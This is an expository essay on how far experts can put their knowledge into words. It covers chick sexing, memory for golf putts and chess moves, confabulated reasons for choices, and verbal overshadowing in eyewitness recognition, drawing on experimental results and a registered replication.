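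Feigenbaum concluded that much of a specialist's knowledge is private because the specialist is unable, not unwilling, to share it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." But he added that a second person, whom he called a knowledge engineer, can uncover this knowledge through painstaking analysis, by watching the expert deal with many specific problems.

As more teams built expert systems in the 1980s, they came to call this stage the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Learning linear causal models* links the idea to Feigenbaum's paper and adds that many tasks have no human expert to interview. The name suggests that the work was slow but possible. PUFF took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than ten weeks of one engineer's labour, which Feigenbaum thought surprisingly little. Cognitive task analysis is also slow, and Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to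 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise.

Expert systems never dominated business computing. In *Knowledge Acquisition*, a brief retrospective, Tom Gruber recalls that many succeeded at diagnosis, classification and design, but says that companies preferred simpler programs built on databases. Their limited commercial success is therefore weak evidence of how much experts can put into words.

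### Sexing day-old chicks

Chick sexing is a harder test, because it depends on the eye and its practitioners often say they cannot explain it. Hatcheries want to separate females, which will lay eggs, from males as soon as the chicks hatch. A sexer opens the vent under the chick's tail and looks for about half a second at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 percent accuracy. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes a sexer on a difficult bird: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

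Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the sexers were seeing. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area on each of 18 photographs. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it told the sexes apart.

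They then tested the description on 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chick sexing. Everyone sorted the 18 photographs twice, without being told how they had done. In between, half of them spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead. According to the sheet, male beads look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, while female ones look flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 percent in the group that read the sheet and fell from 59 to 54.1 percent in the group that didn't. The two groups came from different universities, so this was not a randomised trial, but their accuracy was almost the same at the start.

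Five professionals scored only 72 percent on the same photographs. The photographs came from a guide to rare and difficult types, and the professionals had never worked from pictures, so their score does not mean that a minute's reading beats years of practice. With a live chick, they can press on the bead and watch its shape change. In one photograph, the angle made a hollow bead look rounded, and all five got it wrong. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated that if the types had appeared as often as they do in real flocks, the professionals would have scored 84.1 percent and the instructed novices 89.8 percent.

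The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. Before the novices read the sheet, the photographs they found hard matched those the professionals found hard only weakly, with a correlation of 0.21. Afterwards the correlation was 0.82. This is good evidence that the professionals' judgements depend largely on the shape of the bead, whether or not they are aware of using it.

The sexers' main visual cue could be put into words. They knew they were looking at the bead, and some of them already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results, and took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95 percent accuracy.

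Horsey argues that judgements like these rest on particular features even when they feel like a single overall impression. Birdwatchers, for example, learn to recognise a distant bird by its general look, which they call its "jizz". He describes a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came closer, they saw it was a very common species that had lost its tail. The birdwatchers had evidently been relying on the tail, or on the shape it gave the bird, without knowing it.

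People who know a simple rule still have a good deal to learn through practice. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid chick sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right more than 97 percent of the time to earn anything. A novice who was right 89.8 percent of the time would have owed the hatchery about 27 dollars for every thousand chicks. Professionals took years to learn the rare types in which the shape of the bead is unclear. Biederman and Shiffrar think they could have learned these much faster from an album of labelled photographs, though they could not have learned how to handle the bird that way.

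## Whether experts remember a performance or reconstruct it

When an interviewer asks a surgeon why she stopped cutting, she may remember what she was thinking or work out what she must have been thinking, and her answer could be word for word the same either way.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed a model of when someone's account of how they did a task is likely to be a memory. They held that people can report the information that passes through working memory during the task. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head might say "24 times 30 is 720, 24 times 6 is 144, so 864". They can report the 720 because they had to hold it in mind while working out the 144. But they cannot say how they know that 4 times 6 is 24, because the answer comes to mind without any intermediate result.

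People who think aloud report each thought while it is still in working memory, but people who report afterwards have to retrieve it from long-term memory, and they may have stored only part of it or may confuse it with another occasion. Ericsson and Simon therefore trusted concurrent reports more than later ones, and trusted later ones most when the task was short and people reported immediately afterwards. They also distinguished saying what one is thinking from explaining why one did something, because people who have to give reasons may offer information they never used in the task.

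The model implies that as a skill becomes automatic, people should describe single performances less fully, even if they know more than ever about the skill in general. If a practised procedure runs largely outside working memory, the performer has little to report during it and little to remember afterwards. The prediction holds only for skills that become automatic. Ericsson later joined Arsal and colleagues in disputing that expert putting is automatic, so he could accept this reasoning and still expect expert golfers to have plenty to report.

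### A putt from a moment ago

Beilock and Thomas Carr tested the prediction in 2001. They used the term "expertise-induced amnesia" for the idea that skilled performers recall less about a particular performance than novices do. The term is slightly misleading, because amnesia usually means losing memories, and on their account expert golfers hardly form any of the performance.

Their first experiment compared 16 members of a university golf team with 16 athletes who were new to golf and 16 other undergraduates who had never played. Everyone made 70 putts from the same spot, trying to stop the ball on a square of tape 1.5 metres away. After 20 putts, and again after 50, they wrote down the steps in a typical putt. After the last putt, they were asked without warning to describe that putt. The table gives the average number of steps they described, using the second of the two general descriptions.

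| Group | Typical putt | Putt just made |
|---|---|---|
| Golf team | 8.44 | 5.56 |
| Athletes new to golf | 6.25 | 6.75 |
| Other undergraduates | 5.63 | 7.69 |

The golf team wrote the most about putting in general and the least about their own last putt. But most of the steps missing from their second description concerned assessing the putt, such as reading the green, which fell from an average of 3.69 steps to 1.37. A golfer who has already putted 69 times from one spot has little left to assess, so the team may have left these steps out because they no longer did them. To check this, Beilock and Carr went back to the golfers' general descriptions and removed the steps that had become unnecessary. The groups still differed in the predicted way.

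The evidence about the stroke itself is weaker. The golfers mentioned an average of 4.50 mechanical steps, such as how to stand and swing, for a typical putt and 3.63 for the one they had just taken, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison between groups is more convincing, because the undergraduates mentioned an average of 5.88 mechanical steps for their last putt, significantly more than the golfers did.

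Both groups described the putt after making it, so the delay alone cannot explain why the golfers wrote less than the novices. But counting the steps in a description does not show how many of them the writer remembered. A novice who writes "knees bent" may remember bending them, or may assume that anybody holding a putter does.

The golfers could easily have made their descriptions longer by repeating the steps of a typical putt, which they had written out only 20 putts earlier. They apparently did not, which suggests that experts do not always fill gaps in memory with general knowledge, at least when asked about one particular putt.

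### Putting with a bent club

In their second experiment, Beilock and Carr tried to restore experts' memory of their performances. They recruited 36 golfers who had played for a high-school team for at least two years and 36 people who had never played. Half of each group used a normal putter, and half used a "funny putter", which had an ordinary head on an S-shaped shaft with weights attached arbitrarily. Novices have no practised stroke to disrupt, but experienced golfers using the funny putter cannot rely on theirs and have to attend to the movement again.

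This time people putted from nine different spots, so they always had something to assess. The experimenter asked them, without warning, to describe one putt. They then made ten more, and just before the tenth the experimenter told them to pay close attention because they would have to describe it. Each row of the table shows the average number of steps for 18 people.

| Group | Typical putt | Putt just made, no warning | Putt just made, with warning |
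|---|---|---|---|
| Golfers, normal putter | 8.79 | 7.11 | 8.60 |
| Golfers, funny putter | 10.30 | 11.89 | 11.78 |
| Novices, normal putter | 6.69 | 9.28 | 9.78 |
| Novices, funny putter | 6.67 | 9.11 | 9.83 |

The golfers with the funny putter described their last putt more fully than anyone else, so expertise does not in itself prevent people from remembering. They were also less accurate than the golfers with normal putters, while the funny putter made no significant difference to the novices' accuracy. The same explanation fits the effect of the warning, which lengthened the descriptions of golfers with a normal putter by about one and a half steps but made no difference to those with the funny putter, who were presumably watching their movements already.

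But perhaps the golfers had more to say about the bent putter because it needed more explaining. Arsal and colleagues pointed out that they were describing the putt for a friend, and a friend who plays golf needs much more help with a bent putter than with a normal one.

Another experiment makes this explanation less likely. Beilock, Wierenga and Carr (2002), in *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, had people putt while listening for a target in a stream of spoken words. With a normal putter, experienced golfers putted as well as they did in silence. They later recognised more of the words than novices did, but remembered less about their putts. With the funny putter, they remembered their putts in detail, but the listening task made them putt less accurately, and they recognised fewer of the words.

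Attention can explain why the golfers wrote more and forgot more of the words they had heard when they used the funny putter. They needed their attention for the stroke, while with the normal putter they had some to spare for the words. Wanting to help a friend might also lead someone to write more, but it would not make them forget the words.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained novices on the same putting task. The trained novices' results fell between those of untrained novices and experienced golfers. This makes it less likely that the original difference came from the kind of person who joins a golf team, because the researchers supplied the practice themselves.

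### Do chess players forget how they chose a move?

A chess player can remember which move they made without remembering how they chose it, so strong players' famous memory for their games doesn't necessarily extend to their thinking. The games themselves can be recalled in great detail. After a tournament of very fast games in 1970, Bobby Fischer could recall all 22 of his games, more than 1,000 moves.

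Barr (2024), in *An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia*, tested whether players remember their thinking. He recruited 15 strong players, with Elo ratings above 1900, and 15 weaker ones, with ratings below 1400. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games for every one they lose. In each group, five players had four minutes to choose each move, five had 40 seconds, and five had four minutes but with the pieces in random positions. The random positions were meant to work like the funny putter, by depriving strong players of the familiar patterns that usually suggest a move.

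Everyone played one move in each of four positions. After each of the first two moves, they wrote down their analysis of the position. After each of the other two, they described the move they had just made. Barr counted how many of four phases of thought people mentioned in each answer: assessing the position, trying out a few moves, searching more deeply, and checking that the chosen move was the best. The percentages below are the number of phases people mentioned as a share of those they could have mentioned.

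| Group | Analysis of the position | Description of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, four minutes | 75% | 45% |
| Strong, 40 seconds | 82.5% | 25% |
| Strong, random positions | 55% | 55% |
| Weaker, four minutes | 47.5% | 42.5% |
| Weaker, 40 seconds | 47.5% | 35% |
| Weaker, random positions | 37.5% | 32.5% |

Barr concluded that expertise-induced amnesia occurs in chess. As he had predicted, strong players mentioned fewer phases than weaker ones when they had 40 seconds, but not when they had four minutes. He suggested that the weaker players, who were not beginners, may also have made some moves without much attention.

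The sample is too small to settle the matter. Barr had planned to test 120 players but tested 30. Five people writing two descriptions each could mention at most 40 phases, so the gap between 25 and 35 percent is four phases, and the gap between 45 and 42.5 percent is one.

Barr's two questions were also less alike than those in the golf experiments. Barr asked players to analyse the first two positions, but to describe the later moves so that a friend could repeat them. A friend can repeat a chess move after hearing only "rook to c1", without being told the thinking behind it. The strong players facing random positions answered the same two questions and mentioned as many phases in their descriptions as in their analyses. This favours Barr's interpretation, but there were only five of these players.

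Barr also reports that the philosophers Simon Høffding and Barbara Montero criticized the golf experiments for sorting people by skill and not by how automatic their skill was. The experiment with the funny putter partly addresses this, since the putter changed how much attention golfers gave to putting without changing how experienced they were. Høffding (2018) goes further in *Expertise, mind wandering, and amnesia*, concluding that the idea of expertise-induced amnesia explains little about expertise because it assumes people cannot think and act skillfully at the same time.

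Still, the golf results suggest that people remember less of a movement when they attend to it less. How much experts normally attend to is a separate question, and the answer may differ between a short putt on carpet and a difficult chess position.

### Where an answer comes from when memory fails

An expert who remembers little can still answer a question about why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often answer such questions without remembering anything about the process. They contrasted two kinds of question. Someone who has just given their mother's maiden name usually has no idea how they retrieved it, and says that it just came to them. The same person will talk fluently about why they like a friend or took a job. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people have little or no direct access to the mental process in either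 case. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People often cannot say correctly what influenced a judgement or an action, and sometimes do not notice that their own attitude has changed.
2. They readily give reasons anyway.
3. The reasons they give are causes that seem plausible, whether or not those causes had any effect.
4. Outsiders who only hear about the situation tend to name the same causes.

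The outsiders cannot be remembering the process, because it happened in someone else's head. If they can reach the same answer from general beliefs about what affects people, the person concerned could have done so too. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people construct their answers, and that even correct answers come from general beliefs that happen to fit the case.

One of the experiments they relied on, by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray in 1967, involved people who were afraid of snakes. The experimenters wired each person up to what looked like a heart monitor and played a rhythmic sound that they said was the person's heartbeat. They then showed slides of snakes mixed with slides of the word "SHOCK", and gave an electric shock after each "SHOCK" slide. The sound sped up when the word appeared but never when a snake did. Other people heard the same sounds and saw the same slides, but believed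 the sounds were noise.

Afterwards the experimenters asked everyone to approach a 30-inch boa constrictor and touch it if they could. Those who thought they had been hearing their own hearts went closer. The usual explanation is that they inferred from the steady heartbeat that snakes did not frighten them much. But when the experimenters asked them how frightened of snakes they were, they did not report less fear.

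Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern in most of the comparable studies they reviewed. They also wrote to the researchers to ask whether the people whose behaviour changed most had reported the largest changes in attitude. Only three still had the data, and the correlation was close to zero in all three. This is a small sample, but the published papers also contained little about the correlation, which Nisbett and Wilson took as a sign that it was usually weak.

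A 1970 experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell shows more directly that people can reconstruct a memory. Participants wrote an essay against their own opinion, believing they had chosen to, and their opinion moved towards the one in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held their new opinion all along, although their original answers showed otherwise. A comparison group remembered its earlier opinions accurately.

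### What the argument leaves open

The agreement between participants and outsiders shows that participants could have reached their answers without remembering the process, but it doesn't show that they did. For example, an outsider could guess that someone multiplying 24 by 36 would split the 36 into 30 and 6, but the person who did the calculation may remember doing that.

Ericsson and Simon replied that their own model would predict many of the failures. People cannot report information that never entered working memory, and those who approached the boa may never have thought "my heart stayed steady, so I must be all right". Other experimenters had waited too long to ask, or had asked for reasons instead of thoughts. On this view, the failures show which questions people cannot answer from memory, but do not imply that people have no access to their thinking.

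Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised another objection in 1978, pointing out that experimenters often identify the true cause by comparing groups. Someone who touched the snake had no way of knowing how close they would have gone without the false heartbeat, and the experimenter could find out only by testing other people. A person might therefore remember every thought they had and still fail to name the cause the experimenter had in mind.

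In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) also criticize researchers who studied choice in the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone decides by giving each feature of an option a weight and adding up the results. But many people use a shortcut, such as looking only at the feature that matters most to them. If researchers assume the wrong method, they may mark an accurate description of how someone chose as a mistake.

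### Choosing a home to rent

Morris and colleagues, writing in *Nature Communications*, tested how well people could report how they made choices, allowing for the different methods people might use. They ran five studies with 1,144 people in total. In the basic task, people made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, which differed in nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then rated how much weight they had given to each feature and said which shortcuts, if any, they had used. The researchers estimated the actual weights and methods from the choices and compared them with what people said.

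The researchers calculated the correlation between each person's nine reported weights and the nine estimated weights. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets rose and fell exactly together. The average was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a study of films, in which people had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which made their behaviour easy to describe. Excluding them, and the people in the film study who did the same, lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at reporting how they had combined the features than at reporting how much each one had mattered. Those who used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report using it as those who did not use it, a much weaker link between report and behaviour than the one for weights.

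Morris and colleagues tested whether outsiders could do as well by showing new participants all of one person's choices and paying them for accurate guesses about that person's weights and method. These observers could look for patterns in the choices as well as rely on general beliefs, but they were still less accurate than the people who had made the choices. Those people also did better than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

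This is good evidence against the claim that people's accurate reports rest only on beliefs they share with everyone else, but it does not quite prove that people remember how they chose. Someone who has always hated traffic noise could correctly report giving it a heavy weight without recalling any of the 100 choices. They would be constructing the report from a dislike that an observer would not know about, which would make it more accurate than a stranger's.

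People are also much more likely to remember accurately how they chose a home than how they putted. Choosing a home involves comparing features that are easy to name, so by Ericsson and Simon's model much of the relevant information should pass through working memory. A golfer deciding how hard to hit the ball has no such features to compare. The accuracy that Morris and colleagues found therefore gives some reason to trust a surgeon's explanation of why she chose one operation over another, but much less reason to trust her account of how hard she pressed with the scalpel.

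## When putting something into words makes it harder to recognise or repeat

Describing something can also make it harder to recognise. In 1990, the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, half the viewers spent five minutes writing down everything they remembered about the robber's face, while the others listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to succeed.

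Describing something in words can make it harder to recognise or repeat, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. It surprised memory researchers because putting things into words usually helps people remember them. According to *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (Melcher and Schooler, 1996), the original researchers found that describing a face or a colour made it harder to recognise, but describing a spoken statement slightly improved people's memory of it. Picturing the face again did no harm. The problem seemed to come from describing things that are hard to put into words.

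Researchers later reported similar harm in tasks unrelated to witnesses. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reviews experiments on voices, music, abstract figures, reasoning and judgement. People who thought aloud did worse on insight problems, which are hard to solve step by step, but not on problems suited to step-by-step reasoning. People who analysed why they liked or disliked several strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than people who only tasted them did. The result for insight problems complicates Ericsson and Simon's preference for thinking aloud over later reports, because reporting thoughts aloud can make a person worse at solving the problem even when the report is accurate.

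### A mistake in the replication

Researchers soon doubted the size of the effect on faces. Some experimenters had found no effect, and when Christian Meissner and John Brigham pooled the available experiments in 2001, they found a much smaller one than the original. In 2012, Gregory Francis calculated that the published experiments included more statistically significant results than such small samples should produce, a sign that some failures had gone unpublished.

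Alogna, Attaya and colleagues therefore repeated the robbery experiment in 31 laboratories for *Registered replication report* (2014). Schooler helped write the instructions and supplied the original video and photographs, and every laboratory registered its plans in advance.

Then one of the laboratories noticed that the shared instructions had two tasks in the wrong order. In the experiment behind the 25-point difference, people did an unrelated task for 20 minutes, described the robber, and went straight on to the photographs. Under the shared instructions, people described the robber as soon as the video ended and then did a crossword for 20 minutes. Before anyone had analysed the results, the organisers decided to run the intended order as well, and 22 of the laboratories did so.

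The mistake turned out to be useful because each replication could be compared with an original result. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler had used the early description in another of their 1990 experiments, with a ten-minute gap before the photographs. The table shows how many people picked the robber, with figures from *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups* (Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, 2018).

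| Experiment | Described the robber | Did not describe him |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, description straight after the video | 49% | 71% |
| 2014, description straight after the video | 51% | 55% |
| 1990, description 20 minutes later | 39% | 64% |
| 2014, description 20 minutes later | 38% | 54% |

When people described the robber straight away, the pooled deficit was 4 points, and the true figure probably lies between 1 and 7. When they waited 20 minutes, it was 16 points, and the true figure probably lies between 12 and 20. A drop of 16 points from 54 is a loss of about three in every ten correct identifications.

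The 16-point deficit is hard to dismiss because all 22 laboratories found a difference in the same direction. None of the 31 laboratories could have established the 4-point deficit on its own, and in ten of them the people who described the robber did slightly better. Anyone who only counted the laboratories' successes and failures would have concluded that describing the robber early has no effect.

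The first estimate of 22 points may have been too high, since the original experiment was so small that its margin of error ran from less than 1 point to 44. The fall to 4 points therefore does not necessarily mean that the effect has faded since 1990, although Schooler himself had remarked that later researchers kept finding smaller effects than he had.

### Which delay matters?

Changing when people described the robber also changed two delays. Those who described him late did so 20 minutes after seeing him, then looked at the photographs immediately. Those who described him early did so just after seeing him, then waited 20 minutes before looking at the photographs. Alogna and colleagues could not tell which delay was responsible.

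If describing someone harms recognition only when the line-up follows within minutes, it will seldom affect a real police case, because witnesses rarely see a line-up that soon. If the harm comes from waiting before giving the description, it could affect most cases, because witnesses rarely describe anyone the moment a crime ends.

Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues, in *Nonlinear effect amplification*, varied the timing in an online experiment with 4,501 American adults. People who described the robber after 5 or 10 minutes recognised him about as often as people who had listed countries and capitals. Describing him after 15 minutes lowered recognition by 7 points, and after 20 minutes by 6. In a second experiment, with 3,174 people, the drop was 3 points at 11 minutes, 5 at 12.5 and 8 at 14.

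Protzko and colleagues conclude that the effect grows abruptly between 12 and 14 minutes after people see the face, but a gradual increase would also fit their data, because each estimate could be wrong by five or six points in either direction. A curve with a sudden rise did fit better than a straight line, but they fitted both to only seven averages.

The people who described the robber at 14 minutes went straight on to the photographs, while those who described him at 15 minutes did five minutes of puzzles before seeing them. The two groups had almost the same deficit, which suggests that the wait before the description matters more than the wait after it. This evidence is weak, because the groups come from two different experiments and five minutes may be too short for anyone to recover.

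In pilot tests, Protzko and colleagues found the effect among people using desktop computers but not among those using phones or tablets, so they allowed only desktop computers in the main experiments. They also found that one minute of describing did as much harm as five.

### Why describing a face might do harm

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler originally proposed that describing a face interferes with the visual memory of it. A witness who has written "thin face, dark hair" may later compare photographs with those words instead of with the face they saw. If so, worse descriptions should do more harm, and the harm should be limited to what the person described.

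Some evidence suggests that describing a face harms recognition when the description is bad. Meissner and colleagues found the largest effect when they made people fill 25 lines with description, guessing if necessary. But many other researchers have found no relationship between how well people describe a face and how well they recognise it later. There is also good evidence that the harm spreads to faces people did not describe. When people saw a man's face and a woman's face, describing either one impaired their recognition of both. In another experiment, people saw thirteen faces and described only the last. They became worse at recognising the other twelve, even though a faulty description of one face cannot have replaced their memories of the others.

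*Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (Schooler, 2002) argues from findings like these that describing something changes how people process what they see next. People normally recognise a face as a whole, but to describe it they have to go through the eyes, nose and chin one at a time. They may then examine the photographs in the same piecemeal way. If so, describing one face should also make it harder to recognise faces that nobody described, and the effect should wear off as people return to their usual way of looking. A task that directs attention to details should do similar harm, even if people don't describe anything.

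Neil Macrae and Helen Lewis tested the last prediction in 2001 with large letters made of smaller ones, such as a big S built from little Js. After watching the robbery video, people who reported the small letters recognised the robber less often than a control group, and people who reported the large letters recognised him more often. Other experimenters have removed the harm by having people listen to music or work through a maze before the recognition test. But Chin and Schooler acknowledge that surprisingly few researchers had tried to measure the proposed change in processing directly.

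Describing a face may also make people cautious. Joseph Clare and Stephan Lewandowsky suggested in 2004 that spending five minutes trying to describe a face shows people how hard the task is, and that they then prefer to say the robber is "not present". If so, describing should protect innocent people when the robber is missing from the photographs, and should not impair recognition when everyone has to choose somebody. Clare and Lewandowsky found both results. But other experimenters have found that describing impairs recognition even when people have to choose, so caution cannot be the whole explanation.

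### Separating poor memory from caution

The robber was always among the photographs in the 1990 and 2014 experiments. Mickes and Wixted (2015), in *On the applied implications of the "Verbal Overshadowing Effect"*, pointed out that researchers also need line-ups in which an innocent suspect takes his place. A more cautious witness will identify fewer people, both guilty and innocent, whereas a witness with a poorer memory will find it harder to tell the guilty from the innocent, however willing that witness is to choose.

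Wilson and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind with nearly 3,900 people. In two, people saw a line-up of six photographs. In the other two, they saw a single photograph and had to say whether it was the robber, as witnesses sometimes do soon after a crime. In the table, "early" means people wrote their description straight after the video, and "late" means 20 minutes later. The percentages for innocent suspects in the line-ups are estimates, because no particular photograph was the suspect.

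| Test | Robber identified, described / not | Innocent suspect identified, described / not |
|---|---|---|
| Line-up, early | 52% / 49% | 9% / 11% |
| Line-up, late | 38% / 62% | 7% / 9% |
| Single photograph, early | 57% / 65% | 18% / 29% |
| Single photograph, late | 43% / 68% | 17% / 25% |

People who had described the robber identified fewer innocent suspects in all four experiments, so describing him made them more cautious. When they described him early, caution seems to have been the only effect. In the experiment with a single photograph, for example, identifications of the robber fell by 8 points, but identifications of innocent men fell by 11.

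People who described the robber late were also worse at telling him from innocent men. Wilson and colleagues measured this with a score that takes account of how confident people were. For single photographs, the score is the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the robber's photograph was more inclined to say "that's him" than a randomly chosen person who saw an innocent man's. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect memory 1. People who described the robber late scored 0.70, against 0.77 for those who did not describe him. With an early description, the scores were 0.76 and 0.74, which did not differ significantly.

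Wilson and colleagues think late descriptions do more harm because people have forgotten the details that distinguish the robber from similar men. They found the word "cheek" 127 times in the early descriptions and 89 times in the late ones. Uses of "moustache", which they considered no help in telling the men apart, rose from 59 to 140. They then gave each of 128 students who had not seen the video one description and asked them to pick out the robber from eight photographs. Fourteen percent succeeded with an early description and 3 percent with a late one.

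Someone guessing among eight photographs would be right about 12 percent of the time, so the early descriptions were almost useless, and the late ones may have pointed readers towards the wrong man. A witness who relies on their own late description could be misled in the same way. This revives the original explanation in a limited form, though the percentages correspond to only about nine correct choices in one group and two in the other. Wilson and colleagues also accept that the people who described the robber early may have relied less on what they wrote, because they had 20 minutes to forget it. Adding a second 20-minute gap after a late description would help test this.

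Caution is the best-supported explanation for the small effect of an early description. A late description seems to harm recognition too, but how much of its effect comes from each is uncertain. When Protzko and colleagues left out everyone who had answered "not present", the deficit at 15 minutes remained, but the one at 20 minutes disappeared except when people had described the robber for only one minute. Neither caution nor a misleading description easily explains why describing one face makes people worse at distinguishing others, which is the best reason to keep the idea of a change in processing.

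This effect may have no single cause. *When Do Words Hurt?*, by Brown, Brandimonte and colleagues, proposes that several processes contribute and that their importance varies with the task. Kleider-Offutt and Meacham (2026), in *When words paint the picture*, still give reluctance to choose and disrupted memory as alternative explanations.

A late description made people less likely to recognise the robber, but the practical effect for a court may be smaller than the 16-point deficit suggests. Wilson and colleagues found that when people were highly confident in identifying a suspect from a line-up, the suspect was the robber 91 percent of the time after a late description and 95 percent of the time without one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

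### When taste is better than vocabulary

Melcher and Schooler predicted that describing something would most impair later recognition in people whose perception is better than their vocabulary. Beginners have little perceptual skill to disrupt, and trained experts have the vocabulary to describe what they perceive. People in between perceive more than they can say, so their descriptions leave out much of what they would otherwise use to recognise something.

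Melcher and Schooler tested this with 107 people and red wine. The 39 novices drank red wine less than once a month. The 43 intermediate drinkers had it about seven times a month but had little or no training. The 25 experts worked in the wine trade or had taken several wine courses. Everyone tasted a wine from an opaque cup, then either solved a crossword or described the wine precisely enough for someone else to recognise it. They then tried to pick it out from four wines. In one set, the wine they had tasted was a Californian Cabernet Sauvignon, and the others were two Beaujolais-style wines and a Hungarian red.

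As predicted, describing the first wine impaired recognition only among the intermediate drinkers. When everyone repeated the task with a second set of wines, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. The effect has also faded over repeated trials in other experiments, so Melcher and Schooler concentrated on the first wine. Their finding therefore comes from comparing two groups of about 20 intermediate drinkers, with one attempt per person. The drinkers had also chosen their own level of experience, so the three groups may have differed in other ways.

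Melcher and Schooler addressed the last problem in 2004 by training people to recognise mushrooms. They assigned some to perceptual training, which taught them to do this by sight, and others to conceptual training, which emphasised knowledge they could put into words. Chin and Schooler report that describing a mushroom made people worse at recognising it after perceptual training and better after conceptual training. This is stronger evidence than the wine experiment because the researchers created the difference in expertise themselves.

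Marte Fallshore and Schooler came closer to measuring the gap between perception and vocabulary. They found that describing a face made people worse at recognising it if the face was of their own race, but not if it was of another race. They then asked other people to identify the faces from the written descriptions. Participants recognised faces of their own race better, but their descriptions of those faces were no more useful to others. The gap between what participants could recognise and what they could convey was therefore larger for own-race faces, the ones that describing made harder to recognise.

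There is reasonable evidence that describing something does the most harm when perceptual skill exceeds vocabulary. The chick-sexing experiment, in which novices improved after reading a description, is consistent with this, because they read an accurate description of the right feature instead of composing a poor one themselves. But researchers need to measure both perceptual skill and vocabulary before the experiment. Otherwise they can explain almost any result afterwards by saying that the people who got worse must have had too few words.

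The role of expertise also fits more than one explanation of the harm. People with perceptual training may write inadequate descriptions and then rely on them. Or, as Chin and Schooler point out, they may have learned to recognise a mushroom as a whole, and describing its parts may disrupt that.

### Describing a putt

Describing a putt might not do the same harm as describing a face, because a golfer has to repeat a movement rather than recognise something. Flegal and Anderson tested whether it does, in an experiment that *Novice motor performance* (Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues, 2012) describes. Eighty golfers putted from 183 centimetres until they had holed three in a row. They then spent five minutes either describing what they remembered of their putting or doing an unrelated verbal task, and putted again until they had holed another three in a row.

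The 40 more skilled golfers had played for almost nine years and reported an average score of 42.5 over nine holes. Par for nine holes is usually about 36, so they were not experts. In this group, those who described their putting needed twice as many putts to succeed again as those who had done the other task. The 40 less skilled golfers averaged 54.6, and describing their putting had no significant effect on them. The University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?* calls them novices, but they had been playing for about six years.

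Needing twice as many putts does not mean putting half as well. If a golfer has the same chance p of holing every putt, the average number needed to hole three in a row is:

putts needed = (1 + p + p²) / p³

A golfer who holes 70 percent of putts needs an average of 6.4 putts to hole three in a row, while one who holes 52 percent needs 12.7. So a fall of 18 percentage points would be enough to double the number of putts needed. Luck also affects the count a good deal, because a golfer who misses after two successes has to start again. With only about 20 skilled golfers in each condition, a few unlucky ones could have a large effect on the result.

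Flegal and Anderson suggested that memory for facts competes with memory for skills. By thinking hard about facts they can state, golfers may temporarily disrupt the procedural knowledge they need for the stroke. Better golfers rely more on procedural knowledge, so describing the stroke should harm their putting more. Alternatively, golfers who have just described their stroke may keep attending to its parts when they putt again, in which case the harm would come from attention and not directly from words. Flegal and Anderson thought of these explanations after seeing the results, and their experiment could not distinguish between them.

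### Describing a skill one has only just learned

Chauvel and colleagues asked whether describing their movements might help beginners instead. French law expects secondary-school pupils to learn to put the movements they practise in physical education into words, and many coaches believe this helps. The researchers taught putting to 80 people who had never played golf. Half started 225 centimetres from the hole and moved closer, and they holed about half their putts. The others started at 25 centimetres and moved back, and they holed 87 percent. People who miss a lot tend to try out rules for improving, while people who learn with few errors form fewer rules.

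After 160 putts, half of each group spent three minutes describing what they had attended to, while the others did a word search. Everyone then took 40 putts from a new distance of 125 centimetres. The table shows the average number holed.

| Group | Last practice distance | New distance |
|---|---|---|
| Many errors, described | 26.3 | 28.8 |
| Many errors, did not describe | 24.8 | 30.5 |
| Few errors, described | 30.4 | 27.8 |
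| Few errors, did not describe | 30.6 | 28.9 |

For people who had learned with many errors, the new distance was shorter and so easier. Among them, those who had not described their putting improved by nearly six putts, while those who had described it improved by two or three, a statistically significant difference. For people who had learned with few errors, the new distance was longer, and describing their putting did not significantly affect how far their scores fell.

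This result fits poorly with the idea that describing a skill damages procedural knowledge. The people who learned with few errors had fewer rules and presumably relied more on procedural knowledge, so describing the skill should have harmed them most. If anything, the opposite happened. Chauvel and colleagues suggest that describing a skill distorts the rules a person can state, which would harm only people who still use those rules.

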